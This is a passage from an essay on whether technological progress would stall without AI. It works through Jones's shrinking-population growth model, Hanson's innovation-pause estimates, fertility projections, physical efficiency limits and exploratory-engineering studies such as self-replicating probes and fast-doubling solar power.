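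Economists are still looking for data that can distinguish between the models. Zhang Chen's forthcoming paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Economic growth and the rise of large firms* (2026), compares a class of search models with the sizes of companies. Under common assumptions, only one model in the class fits two patterns together: companies of different sizes grow at the same average rate, and the largest ones become relatively more common. Tests like this can show which kind of search resembles the economy's past, but not what remains to be found.

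### A tail nobody has seen

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a Pareto tail with β = 3, but no idea can have a quality above 50. After a thousand attempts, the best idea typically has a quality of about 10. Even without the limit, the chance of having found anything above 50 by then would be less than 1 per cent, so a complete record of the attempts would almost certainly look the same whether or not the limit existed. A Pareto curve would fit that record very well, but researchers who extended it to a million attempts would expect the best idea to have a quality of about 100, twice what is possible.

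Every estimate of the tail has this weakness, because how much remains depends on the part of the distribution from which nobody has yet drawn an idea. The models are more useful for showing what has to be true for progress to stop or continue. Agrawal and colleagues call it "trivial" to produce explosive growth in models of combinatorial search, so they restrict their own model to steady growth. Assuming a bounded tail produces a ceiling just as easily. In some fields, known physical laws set a bound independently of these models, which is better evidence for a ceiling than any curve.

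The number of combinations is poor evidence that much of value remains. If quality has an upper limit, even the best of 10^80 recipes cannot exceed it. If quality has an exponential tail, the best of 10^80 recipes has a quality of about 184, compared with 13.8 for the best of a million, so multiplying the number of recipes by 10^74 improves the best one about thirteenfold. With a bell curve, the improvement is only about fourfold. The combinations would contain enormous value only if the distribution of quality had a thick tail, which counting them cannot establish.

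Even these figures assume that each recipe's quality is independent of every other's. Jones calls correlation between recipes that share ingredients a useful extension and leaves it for later work. A loaf with slightly more salt is much like the original, and most variants of a useless machine are also useless. This similarity makes searching easier, because one good recipe suggests that similar ones are worth trying. But a million variants may amount to only a few independent chances of finding something much better, so the number of combinations overstates how many opportunities remain.

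## How far people alone would get

In all these models, somebody has to make the attempts, and in Kortum's, nobody has a reason to make them once the population and its skills stop growing. How far people would get without AI therefore depends partly on how many people there are. Women in rich countries, and in many poorer ones, now have too few children to keep the population constant. Jones worked out what the standard growth models predict if fertility falls that low worldwide.

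### A shrinking population

Jones assumes that every worker has some chance of producing an idea, so the number of researchers in the idea production function equals the population, N. He also assumes that N shrinks at a constant rate η, which leaves N(0) × e^(−ηt) people after t years, and that income per person rises in proportion to technology, A.

Suppose that ideas do not get harder to find, so that β is zero. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. If it grows at a rate g today, it will grow at only g × e^(−ηt) after t years. Adding up all that growth gives

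A(t) = A(0) × exp[(g/η) × (1 − e^(−ηt))]

Over time, e^(−ηt) falls towards zero and technology approaches a final level of A(0) × exp(g/η). With 1 per cent growth today and a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year, g/η is 1, so the final level is about 2.7 times today's. Income per person therefore rises towards a ceiling about 170 per cent above today's level.

If ideas do get harder to find, technology grows at the rate α × N^λ × A^(−β), where a λ below 1 allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. The solution is

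A(t) = A(0) × [1 + (βg/λη) × (1 − e^(−ληt))]^(1/β)

and the final level is A(0) × [1 + βg/(λη)]^(1/β). Jones tries two pairs of values that fit the evidence of Bloom and colleagues. With β = 3 and λ = 1, the final level is the cube root of 4, or 1.59 times today's. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, it is the square root of 3.67, or 1.91 times. Income per person therefore ends up about 60 to 90 per cent above today's.

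Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet. It is a ceiling case in which the limit comes from the total amount of research people will ever do, not from how much remains to be discovered or how clever people are. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, all its future research will add up to only 100 years of research at today's level.

Jones reports that technology would get halfway to its final level in 85 to 133 years if ideas get harder to find, and in about 250 years if they do not. Those times match a decline of 0.5 per cent a year, which he uses later in the paper, not the 1 per cent he uses for his income figures. For a 1 per cent decline, his formulas give 49 to 73 years and 97 years respectively.

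The result depends heavily on how fast the population shrinks, which depends on the fertility rate, the average number of children a woman has in her lifetime. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, quoted by the economics blogger Noah Smith, calculates that a rate of 1.56 shrinks a population by about 0.9 per cent a year and a rate of 0.75 by about 3.35 per cent. South Korea's rate is already close to 0.75. The table applies Jones's formulas to three rates of decline, with 1 per cent growth at the start.

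| Population shrinks each year by | Final income if ideas get harder to find | Time to get halfway | Final income if they do not | Time to get halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–150% above today's | 85–133 years | 640% above today's | 250 years |
| 1% | 60–90% above | 49–73 years | 170% above | 97 years |
| 3.35% | 24–34% above | 18–25 years | 35% above | 23 years |

Income per person has no ceiling if the population keeps growing. When ideas get harder to find, income per person eventually grows at λ/β times the rate of population growth. With β = 2 and λ = 0.75, population growth of 1.16 per cent a year would raise income per person by 0.43 per cent a year.

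Governments might respond by paying people to have more children. In Jones's model, there is a reason to do this, because parents don't take into account that their children may have ideas that benefit everybody, and so have fewer children than would be best for their own descendants. But governments could act too late. As the population shrinks and knowledge accumulates, the ideas that an extra person could contribute become small compared with what people already know. In Jones's example, it becomes too late when productivity growth falls to 0.1 per cent a year. After that, even the best policy ends in a shrinking population, and once the decline under that policy begins, income rises by only another 31 per cent. If productivity grows by 1 per cent today and the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year, the world would reach that point in about 235 years.

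### A population that stays the same

A constant population would never hit this ceiling, because its cumulative research effort keeps growing. With η at zero, the equation for ideas that get harder to find becomes

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

If β is 3 and g is 1 per cent, technology reaches 1.6 times today's level after 100 years, 3.1 times after 1,000 and 6.7 times after 10,000. A population that shrinks by 1 per cent a year also ends up at 1.6 times today's level, because the total research it ever does equals the research done in those first 100 years.

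This calculation is only an illustration, because it applies a value of β that economists estimated from less than a century of data to the next ten thousand years. If β were 1, technology would be 11 times today's level after 1,000 years and 101 times after 10,000. The calculation also leaves out changes in the share of people who do research, in their education and in their instruments, as well as any loss of knowledge and any physical limits. A is also a poor guide to particular discoveries because it measures average productivity, which might barely change even if people cured most diseases.

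Still, it shows how long the "eventually" in Bostrom's conjecture can be. On these numbers, a capability that needed technology at ten times today's level would take about 33,000 years to arrive, nearly three times as long as people have been farming.

### Hanson's innovation pause

The economist Robin Hanson reached a conclusion close to Jones's with a simpler argument. In *Shrinking Economies Don’t Innovate*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that two forces have long been roughly in balance. People pick the easiest and most valuable innovations first, but a richer world with better technology finds the remaining ones more easily. If the pace of innovation depends on the size of the world economy, an economy that shrinks to a tenth of its peak will innovate at no more than a tenth of its peak rate.

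If an economy keeps shrinking by the same percentage every year, each year adds less to its cumulative output than the year before, and the total approaches a limit, just as cumulative research effort does in Jones's model. A reader objected that this describes a slowdown and not a halt, which is true of any particular year.

Hanson also expects a shrinking economy to undo some of its earlier progress. Companies invest in large factories and complicated systems because they can spread the cost over many customers. With fewer customers every year, they would go back to methods that are cheaper to set up but more expensive to run, and they would patch old systems instead of replacing them. Jones leaves this out of his equations and also assumes that knowledge is never lost. He notes that if knowledge decayed at a constant rate, living standards in a shrinking population would fall instead of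 levelling off. Henrich describes a small-scale loss of knowledge in Tasmania.

In Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, Hanson estimates how much innovation is still to come. He imagines two economies that start at the same size. One doubles every D years, and the other halves every H years. Everything the shrinking economy will ever produce adds up to a finite total, which the growing one produces in

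T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

years. Since 1980 the world economy has doubled about every 24 years. Suppose that it goes on doing so for another 30 years and then starts to shrink, and that fertility settles at 1.48, which would halve the population every 60 years. Hanson assumes that the economy shrinks at the same pace. T is then 23.9 × log₂(1 + 60/23.9), or about 43 years. Adding the 30 years before the peak gives 73 years' worth of innovation at the pace people are used to. A fertility rate of 1.68 gives 92 years' worth, and a rate of 1.05 gives 58.

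Hanson therefore expects no more than about 60 to 90 years' worth of innovation before a pause that could last many centuries. This innovation would take longer in calendar time, because people would make the last of the discoveries very slowly during the decline. He thinks the estimate is probably too high, because a real economy would slow down before it began to shrink. In the formula, ideas also get harder to find, so each further 24 years' worth of innovation takes twice as much economic activity as the previous 24.

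Jones's and Hanson's estimates are closer than their different units make them look. Hanson's 58 to 92 years' worth of innovation would raise technology 80 to 150 per cent above today's level if each year's worth adds 1 per cent, as in Jones's example. Jones gets 60 to 90 per cent, but with the decline starting immediately, whereas Hanson allows another 30 years of growth first. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both tie the supply of ideas to a quantity they assume will shrink for ever.

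### When the decline starts and how steep it is

Forecasters disagree about when the world's population will peak. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports the United Nations' central projection, a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The UN has been moving the peak earlier. In 2019 it expected the population to reach 10.9 billion in 2100 and still be growing, and in 2022 it expected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086.

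Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect world population to peak much earlier and lower, at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris (2026) describes their reasons in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. Keeping the world's population stable takes about 2.2 children per woman, not the 2.1 usually quoted for rich countries, because more children die young in poor countries. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that fertility has already fallen to about that level, which the UN's central projection puts two decades away. Recent records favour the lower forecast. In 37 countries with new data, women had about 1.65 million (9.3 per cent) fewer babies than the UN had projected.

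The date of the peak has a fairly small effect on the ceiling. If the number of researchers stays constant until the peak and then falls by 1 per cent a year, with β at 3 and λ at 1, technology ends up about 70 per cent above today's level with a peak in 2056 and about 79 per cent above it with a peak in 2084. The level at which fertility settles afterwards matters much more, as the table shows, but no one has any experience on which to base a forecast of it.

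Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick see nothing in an economy that would push fertility back to near the replacement rate, where demographers once expected it to settle, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They fitted trends for 236 countries since 1950 and found that 219 were falling and none of those was levelling off. They also point out that families can't have fractions of a child, so a small change in how many couples stop at one can lower a generation's fertility from 1.8 children per woman to 1.3.

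Sawyer (2026), in *New Paper*, reproduces their guesses about where fertility will end up: near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America, perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe and 1.8 only in very religious societies. Most of those rates would shrink the population faster than Jones's 1 per cent a year. Pielke, in *The Global Fertility Crisis is Worse than You Think*, cites a calculation by Spears and colleagues that if world fertility stayed at 1.2, only 26 billion more children would ever be born, compared with the roughly 120 billion people born so far. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick say they don't know whether fertility will recover, and a projection that holds one rate constant for centuries mainly shows the consequences of that rate rather than predicting what will happen.

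### Does a shortage of workers speed up technology?

Jones's ceiling exists because the world will do only a finite amount of further research. The ceiling would disappear if that amount were unlimited, as it would be if the number of researchers and their productivity stayed constant indefinitely. Objections that don't show the amount is unlimited imply at most a higher ceiling or a later slowdown.

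Some economists hope that capital will help as populations shrink, since fewer people would share the machines and buildings left by earlier generations. Jones replies that capital wears out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while populations will probably shrink by 1 per cent a year or less, so the inherited capital would be gone long before it made the remaining people rich.

A more serious challenge is the evidence that low birth rates have gone together with faster growth. *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020. In countries that had one fewer birth per 100 people, output per working-age adult grew by about 27 per cent more over the half-century. Total output was no lower, despite there being fewer workers. In the United States, wages also grew faster in areas where birth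 rates had been low.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that companies short of young workers adopt machines and software to replace them. Countries with lower birth rates exported more high-technology goods and took out a larger share of their patents in computing and communications. NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?* (2026) reports that the productivity of labour and capital together grew by about 15 per cent more over 30 years for each point by which the birth rate was lower. The researchers checked several other explanations, including better schooling and more women in paid work, and found that they accounted for little of the pattern.

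Smith doubts the comparison between countries. The main estimate weakens as Acemoglu and colleagues add controls, and it loses statistical significance once they control for education, urbanisation and region together. This suggests that other differences between countries might explain the rest. A version that splits the half-century into two periods stays only just significant. For the American areas, Smith suspects that talented people moved to cities such as Boston and San Francisco for reasons unrelated to births there in 1940.

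Even if the finding is right, it may not apply to discovery. Smith notes that a company in Boston can patent a robot that a factory in Indiana buys, and countries borrow from one another in the same way. Japan can have few children and still use what Americans invent. If a smaller world population produced fewer ideas, every country would have fewer to borrow, and a comparison between countries would not show the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues themselves expect most of the response to come from adopting technology, which patents measure only indirectly.

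Their evidence from the Second World War supports the same conclusion. Military deaths removed mainly young men, while civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages. Across 31 countries, losing 1 per cent of the population in military deaths was associated with income per person about 9 per cent higher in 1985, while losing 1 per cent in civilian deaths was associated with income about 4 per cent lower, although the civilian estimate is imprecise. The economists conclude that growth came from the scarcity of young workers, not from the smaller population. Jones's argument is about the size of the population, so these results do little to weaken it.

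The finding is a bigger problem for Hanson, who ties innovation to the size of the world economy, because Acemoglu and colleagues found that total output did not fall with lower birth rates. If automation could keep the world economy at a constant size while the population shrank, Hanson's premise would imply that innovation continues and the pause never comes. But keeping the economy at that size would require each worker to produce ever more, without limit. Eventually machines would have to do nearly everything, which is hard to imagine without AI.

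The data also don't include the conditions that matter here. Fernández-Villaverde points out that hardly any country had very low fertility in 1950, or even in 1980. Smith mentions a study by Hayashi (2025) in which lower birth rates seem to help countries above the replacement rate and harm those below it. Acemoglu and colleagues reply that Hayashi's result depends on the sample and method, but they warn against extrapolating from their own findings to faster declines. For now, their evidence is a good reason to expect higher incomes during the early decades of population ageing. It changes the estimate of when growth in living standards would slow, but it doesn't show that the ceiling on discovery would go away.

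### Fewer people with more education

Parents who have fewer children tend to spend more on each child's education. *R&D-based Growth in the Post-modern Era* builds this choice into a growth model and concludes that the medium-run outlook is much better than models based on headcount imply. The long-run outlook depends on whether skills can keep rising for ever.

Jones thinks education can raise the ceiling on technology by a fixed amount but can't offset a shrinking population indefinitely. Sixteen years of school can bring each generation to a high level of skill, but every child starts from nothing. To keep offsetting the decline, the same sixteen years would have to make each generation more capable than the last by a steady percentage, and he knows of no evidence that they do.

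Boikos, Bucci and Sequeira (2022), in *May Human Capital Rescue the Empty Planet?*, disagree. They replace the number of people in the idea production function with total skill, which is the number of people multiplied by their average skill. If average skill grows faster than the population shrinks, total skill rises and technology improves without limit.

Boikos and colleagues also allow for smaller classes, in which pupils learn somewhat more, but the effect is small, so a fast enough decline in population still outweighs the gains from teaching. When they put realistic numbers into this version, technology levels off in the very long run while income per person keeps rising, because each worker keeps getting more skilled. Education might therefore sustain growth in living standards, but technology would still reach a limit without AI, even in a model designed to avoid Jones's conclusion.

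### Researchers from poorer countries

Most people who could do research never get the chance. Jones notes that growth depends on the population of the countries that produce ideas, and that this group could expand to include the whole world. Song and colleagues, whom he cites, observe that people can keep moving to cities even as the total population falls, which would help if city dwellers produce more ideas.

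The gain could be large. With β at 3 and λ at 1, doubling the number of researchers before it shrank by 1 per cent a year would leave technology 91 per cent above today's level instead of 59 per cent. A tenfold increase followed by the same decline would bring technology to 3.1 times today's level, which a constant number of researchers would take 1,000 years to achieve. But the share of people who do research can't exceed 100 per cent, so this too would raise the limit on technology without removing it.

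The supply of potential researchers in poorer countries is growing now, but it would probably start to shrink along with everyone else's, and this may happen sooner than it seems. Hanson expects less innovation from Africa, the last region with high fertility, though incomes, schools and research budgets there can all change. African women have nearly four children each on average, but the UN projects fewer than three by 2050 and close to two by the end of the century. According to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, the steepest recent falls in fertility have been in low- and middle-income countries.

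### Groups that keep having children

Some communities have many more children than the people around them. Jones cites research on ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel, who in recent decades have had more than seven children per woman. If most children born into such groups stay in them and have large families too, the groups will make up a growing share of humanity, and the population will eventually stop shrinking.

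Suppose that one person in a thousand belongs to a group that grows by 2 per cent a year, while the rest of the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The world's population would reach its lowest point after about 207 years, at a fifth of today's size, and return to today's level after about 345. By then people would have done roughly 146 years' worth of research at today's rate, so they would be about 200 years behind a world whose population had stayed at today's size.

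This objection removes the ceiling, because cumulative research effort would start growing without limit again, but it leaves a delay of a few centuries, much like Hanson's pause. The calculation assumes that large families persist for many generations, although fertility has fallen in nearly every society that grew richer. It also assumes that the growing groups do as much research as anyone else, but ultra-Orthodox men, for instance, often spend their working lives on religious study. Hanson adds that people might lose the habit of innovating during a long decline, so research might recover later than the population.

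Technology could end the decline. Jones mentions that people might reduce the death rate so far that the population grows despite low fertility, or use AI to produce ideas in place of the missing researchers. Hanson says longer lives and artificial wombs could also help, but warns that people would have to make these inventions work, make them cheap and get them past regulators before the decline had gone too far. In Jones's model, a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year does half of all its remaining research in the first 69 years of the decline.

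## Physical limits and studies of technologies not yet built

Jones and Hanson estimate how much more research people will do, but not how much that research could find. We can work out part of the answer from physics. Where a known law limits every machine of a certain kind, we can compare today's best machine with the limit to see how much it could still improve, without fitting a curve to past progress.

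### From solar cells to spacecraft

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least heat that a computer must give off when it erases one bit of information:

k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An ordinary logic gate erases a bit whenever it overwrites its last output. According to *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026), a fast modern gate uses 6.5 × 10^−16 joules, roughly 225,000 times the limit.

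Most of that room lies beyond today's chip technology. In *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) modelled the energy that conventional chips lose in their transistors and wiring. They estimate a 50% chance that improvement will stop before these chips are about 200 times as efficient as Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, with a range of 50 to 1,000 times. Going further would take a different kind of device. Living cells already contain very efficient molecular machines. Gurses estimates that a ribosome, which assembles proteins, uses about 32 times the minimum energy for each bit of genetic instruction it carries out. Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, has no known minimum energy per step.

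Solar cells have much less room for improvement. A cell with a single light-absorbing material can convert at most 33.7 per cent of the energy in sunlight, because it can't use the lowest-energy light and wastes part of the energy in the highest-energy light. Tandem cells stack two materials that absorb different colours. pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency* gives a limit of up to 43 per cent for tandems of silicon and perovskite, a family of crystals. The Chinese manufacturer LONGi reached 35.5 per cent in July 2026, according to PV Tech's *LONGi reports 35.5% efficiency for silicon-perovskite tandem solar cell*.

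An engine can turn at most 1 − T(cold)/T(hot) of its heat into work, which is about 85 per cent for a gas turbine running at 1,600 °C. The best gas-fired plants reach about 64 per cent. The average fossil-fuel plant reaches 38 per cent, so it has more to gain from existing designs than from any yet to be invented. The physicist Damon Binder notes in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power* that the best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, a ratio that has barely changed in decades.

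Spacecraft are still far below the ultimate speed limit, the speed of light. NASA's Parker Solar Probe, the fastest so far, reached 192 kilometres per second in 2024 as it fell towards the Sun, about 1/1,600 of that limit. Chemical rockets, however, have nearly reached their own limit. According to *Rocket Efficiency*, engines that burn hydrogen and oxygen can expel their exhaust at over 4 kilometres per second, while the most energetic fuel reaction, between lithium and fluorine, gives just over 5.

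| Technology | Best today | Limit | Improvement still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical rocket exhaust | Over 4 km/s | Just over 5 km/s | About 1.2 times |
| Silicon-perovskite solar cells | 35.5% | 43% | 1.2 times |
| Gas-fired power stations | About 64% | About 85% | 1.3 times |
| Energy to make iron and aluminium | About twice the minimum | The minimum | About 2 times |
| Conventional computer chips | 1.4 trillion operations per joule (H100) | About 290 trillion | About 200 times |
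| Spacecraft speed | 192 km/s | 300,000 km/s | 1,600 times |
| Energy per logic operation | 6.5 × 10^−16 J | 2.9 × 10^−21 J | 225,000 times |

Huebner's estimate that 85 per cent of technology lay in the past would suit solar cells quite well, but not spacecraft. For computing, the fit depends on how progress is measured. Gurses finds that the energy per logic operation has fallen about 500-billion-fold since 1950. A further 225,000-fold reduction would reach Landauer's limit, so counted in factors of ten, computing has come two-thirds of the way from 1950's gates to that limit.

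Many of these limits apply only to a particular design, which people can change. LONGi's tandem cell already beats the limit for a single material, and a spacecraft that needs to go faster than chemical fuel allows can use another source of energy. A design close to its limit is therefore only weak evidence that the capability it serves has little room to improve. Efficiency is also only one measure of progress. A solar cell whose efficiency stayed at 43 per cent could still become far cheaper. Nobody has a comparable figure for medicine, algorithms or mathematics.

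### Exploratory engineering and its record

We can't tell from a physical limit alone whether anyone could build a machine that comes close to it. Exploratory engineering, a term from the American engineer Eric Drexler, means working out a design for such a machine to try to show that it could be built.

Its best-known success is the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

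final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket must reach about 11.2 kilometres per second to escape the Earth. With an exhaust speed of 4 kilometres per second, its launch mass must be 16 times its final mass, which is hard but possible. Gunpowder's exhaust speed is less than 1 kilometre per second, so the ratio would be over 70,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore conclude that liquid fuels would work but gunpowder wouldn't, 41 years before any rocket reached space. Drexler explains in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) that people already understood the physics well but lacked the engineering expertise and metalworking to build large vehicles.

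In 1945 Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites, each staying above a fixed point on the equator, could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. Epoch AI calculates that he was about 19 years early. Clarke was right about the orbits but expected the satellites to be space stations with crews. He didn't foresee how small and reliable electronics would become.

Epoch AI acknowledges that it chose both examples because they succeeded, and other ideas have failed. In 1960 the physicist Robert Bussard designed a starship that would collect hydrogen from space with a magnetic field and use it as fuel in a fusion engine. Later calculations by Dana Andrews and Robert Zubrin suggested that the scoop would slow the ship more than the engine could push it, and engineers now propose using the same kind of magnetic field as a brake. In 1960 Clarke also imagined factories that would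 use cheap fusion power to extract metals from seawater, perhaps before the end of the century. Nothing in physics rules out such factories, but nobody has built one.

Nobody has scored exploratory designs systematically, so the closest substitute is the record of futurists' forecasts. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky commissioned a check of predictions in non-fiction by three science fiction writers. Using these writers avoided selecting people who became famous for being right. Of the predictions about technology at least 30 years ahead that the graders could settle, Isaac Asimov got 11 of 15 right, Clarke 85 of 167 and Robert Heinlein 14 of 34.

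Other graders have been much harsher. In *Futurist predictions*, the programmer Dan Luu graded the predictions of well-known futurists and gave Ray Kurzweil 7 per cent and Michio Kaku 3 per cent. Kurzweil's admirers had claimed 86 per cent from the same list of predictions, so the score depends heavily on who awards it. Luu found that the worst forecasters applied a few favourite trends to everything, while the better ones knew one field deeply. This finding favours exploratory engineers, who have to do detailed calculations about one machine.

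Forecasts are also a stricter test, because a forecast with a date is wrong if the technology comes late, whereas no delay can disprove a claim that the technology is possible. Exploratory engineering is therefore more reliable than futurism, but much less informative about when anything will happen.

### Probes to every reachable galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) used the method on perhaps the largest project anyone has studied. They asked whether humanity could send self-copying machines to every galaxy a spacecraft can reach before the expansion of the universe carries that galaxy out of range. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything that happens in nature, and that they will be able to automate any task they can perform.

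A replicator is a machine that lands, builds copies of itself and launches them onward. In 1980 an engineer designed one that would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself. Natural replicators can be much lighter. An acorn weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a factory for more acorns. Armstrong and Sandberg settled on 30 grams for their replicator, including an AI and manipulator arms, and kept 500 tonnes as an upper bound.

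The replicator must carry a rocket to slow down when it arrives. "Eternity in six hours" uses the version of Tsiolkovsky's equation that applies near the speed of light to calculate that a probe with a fission rocket would weigh 35 tonnes and could travel at half the speed of light. A fusion probe would weigh 15 tonnes and travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light, and an antimatter probe would weigh 5 kilograms and travel at 99 per cent. At 99 per cent, a dust grain of about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy the probe, so the paper allows for 40 probes per galaxy, compared with two at the slower speeds.

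Launching them all would take the energy of a star. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed collecting it with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of mirrors and solar collectors orbiting the Sun, and building the swarm from the planet Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would provide 3.9 kilograms of material per square metre, equivalent to a layer of iron half a millimetre thick.

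The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of their energy would be used to launch rock into space, where factories would take five years to turn it into collectors that beam power back to the miners. On these assumptions, each square metre of collector would provide enough power to launch material for about 135 more square metres every year. The total collector area would therefore grow several hundredfold in each five-year round, and the swarm would be complete after about six rounds. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that this would take 31 years, with most of Mercury dismantled in the last four.

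| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch energy, 30-gram replicator | Launch energy, 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes of the swarm's output | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

Armstrong and Sandberg conclude that the task is trivial on a cosmic scale, even with the heavy replicator. If they are right, an enormous amount of technology remains to be discovered within known physics. Their conclusion doesn't settle whether people would develop it without AI. The 30-gram replicator contains an AI, which would rule it out by definition, though they suggest that reprogrammed cells or modified animal brains might do instead. Most of their argument also depends on full automation, which they assume will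 be developed over "the next few millennia". They call showing that such machines fit known physics "the easy part", compared with estimating when, how or whether anyone could build them.

### Building with molecules

Drexler's own case concerns molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build products by putting molecules in exact positions. He described it for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and calculated how the machines might work in *Nanosystems* (1992). Ribosomes assemble proteins by following instructions, so programmable molecular machines can exist. Drexler argued that engineers could design stiffer machines, with gears, bearings and arms made of diamond-like material. He thought these would be accurate enough at room temperature to build a wide range of products, including copies of themselves.

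Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, raised two objections in 2001. He argued that a machine controlling all the atoms in a chemical reaction would need many fingers, which are themselves made of atoms and wouldn't fit in so small a space. The atoms being moved would also stick to the fingers and couldn't be released. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position reactive molecules so that they reacted through ordinary chemistry, as enzymes and ribosomes do.

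Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make steel or silicon chips, so Drexler had to explain what chemistry his machines would use instead. That seems the stronger objection, because to answer it Drexler would have to name particular reactions, not just give a reason why some might exist. Experimenters have since made and broken individual bonds with the tip of a microscope, but this is far short of a working factory. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or range of reactions that such manufacturing would achieve, and called for experiments.

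Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes his timing. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that we can't infer from possible designs how fast people will cross the "wide landscape" of intermediate abilities. He estimated that the 27 years after Drexler's first book had covered 10 to 30 per cent of the distance, leaving one to three centuries. A reader replied that this might be right if human minds did the work, but that machine intelligence could make it much faster. In that case, doing without AI would delay molecular manufacturing by a century or more, though Hanson's percentages are guesses and he asked for better ones.

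### Solar power that doubles in weeks

Binder's study relies on far less new science. He asks how fast an economy with abundant robot labour could expand its solar power. The basic limit is the energy payback time, which is how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If a panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than that allows. He puts the payback time for solar electricity at about 1.6 years with current technology.

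Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to make it last 25 years outdoors. Panels don't need to last that long in an economy that doubles every few weeks, so Binder designed everything to last one year. His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, with two perovskite layers half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Robots would unroll the film over the ground and staple it down. Batteries made mostly from iron ore would store power for the night, and aluminium lines would carry it up to 1,000 kilometres.

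This system would generate the energy used to build it in about 10 days. If all of its output went into building more, it could double in about a week. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time each step takes, which raises the doubling time to 16 days. Across his four designs, the doubling time is between about 10 days and a month, even with long transport delays.

Some parts don't exist yet at the required scale. Tests of the battery's catalyst have lasted only hundreds of hours, not a year, and the known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out after a few doublings of the world's power supply. Binder also warns that robots and computer chips might multiply more slowly than solar panels. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that Binder's analyses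 show that such growth is possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

Still, Binder reached a growth rate more than ten times today's limit mainly by rearranging known materials for a different purpose. The main thing missing is cheap robot labour. If the robots need AI, AI would supply workers here but few discoveries in energy technology beyond those people are already pursuing.

### Adding a clock

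Epoch AI proposed in July 2026 that researchers estimate how long a technology would take to develop, as well as whether it is possible. They would first define the technology precisely, such as a probe that copies itself and travels near the speed of light. They would then state their assumptions about the AIs, such as that each can replace a remote worker and needs a single H100 to run. Finally, they would estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology or what resources they would need.

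Epoch AI argues that few existing studies examine which technologies AI could make possible. Studies of AI's economic effects mostly predict total output, and even a forecast of hundredfold growth would not show whether anyone could build molecular machines. Earlier exploratory engineering rarely includes assumptions about AI, and Binder's work is the only public exception Epoch AI could name. Epoch AI also argues that the future is not too uncertain to study in this way, citing Tsiolkovsky and Clarke and pointing out that showing a plausible route to a technology is easier than predicting when it will arrive.

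The last objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI suggests imagining a billion AIs that only match the best human experts. If they could develop a technology in a few years, a billion cleverer AIs could too. This method can't show that a technology is beyond a superintelligence, because cleverer AIs might succeed where expert-level ones would fail.

The same three steps would work for human researchers without AI. Comparing the two estimates for one technology, made with the same list of missing discoveries, would directly measure the delay from working without AI. The list is difficult to make because a design that needs ten discoveries and one that needs a hundred could look equally sound on paper. If the discoveries must be made in sequence and each has a 10 per cent chance a year, as in the earlier calculation, the first design would take 100 years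 on average and the second 1,000.

Fusion shows how long it can take to build a technology after physicists know it is possible. By the end of the 1930s they knew which reactions power the Sun, so they knew fusion could happen. In December 2022, a controlled fusion reaction for the first time released more energy than lasers had delivered to the fuel target. No fusion plant sells electricity yet.

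## What AI has found that people had not

AI has found a great deal that people had missed in decades or centuries of studying a board game, biology and mathematics. This doesn't show how much longer people would have gone on missing it without AI.

### Go after AlphaGo

People have played Go, a board game with very few rules, for over 2,500 years. Japan has had full-time players since the seventeenth century, and generations of them studied how best to open a game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an AI program made by DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one.

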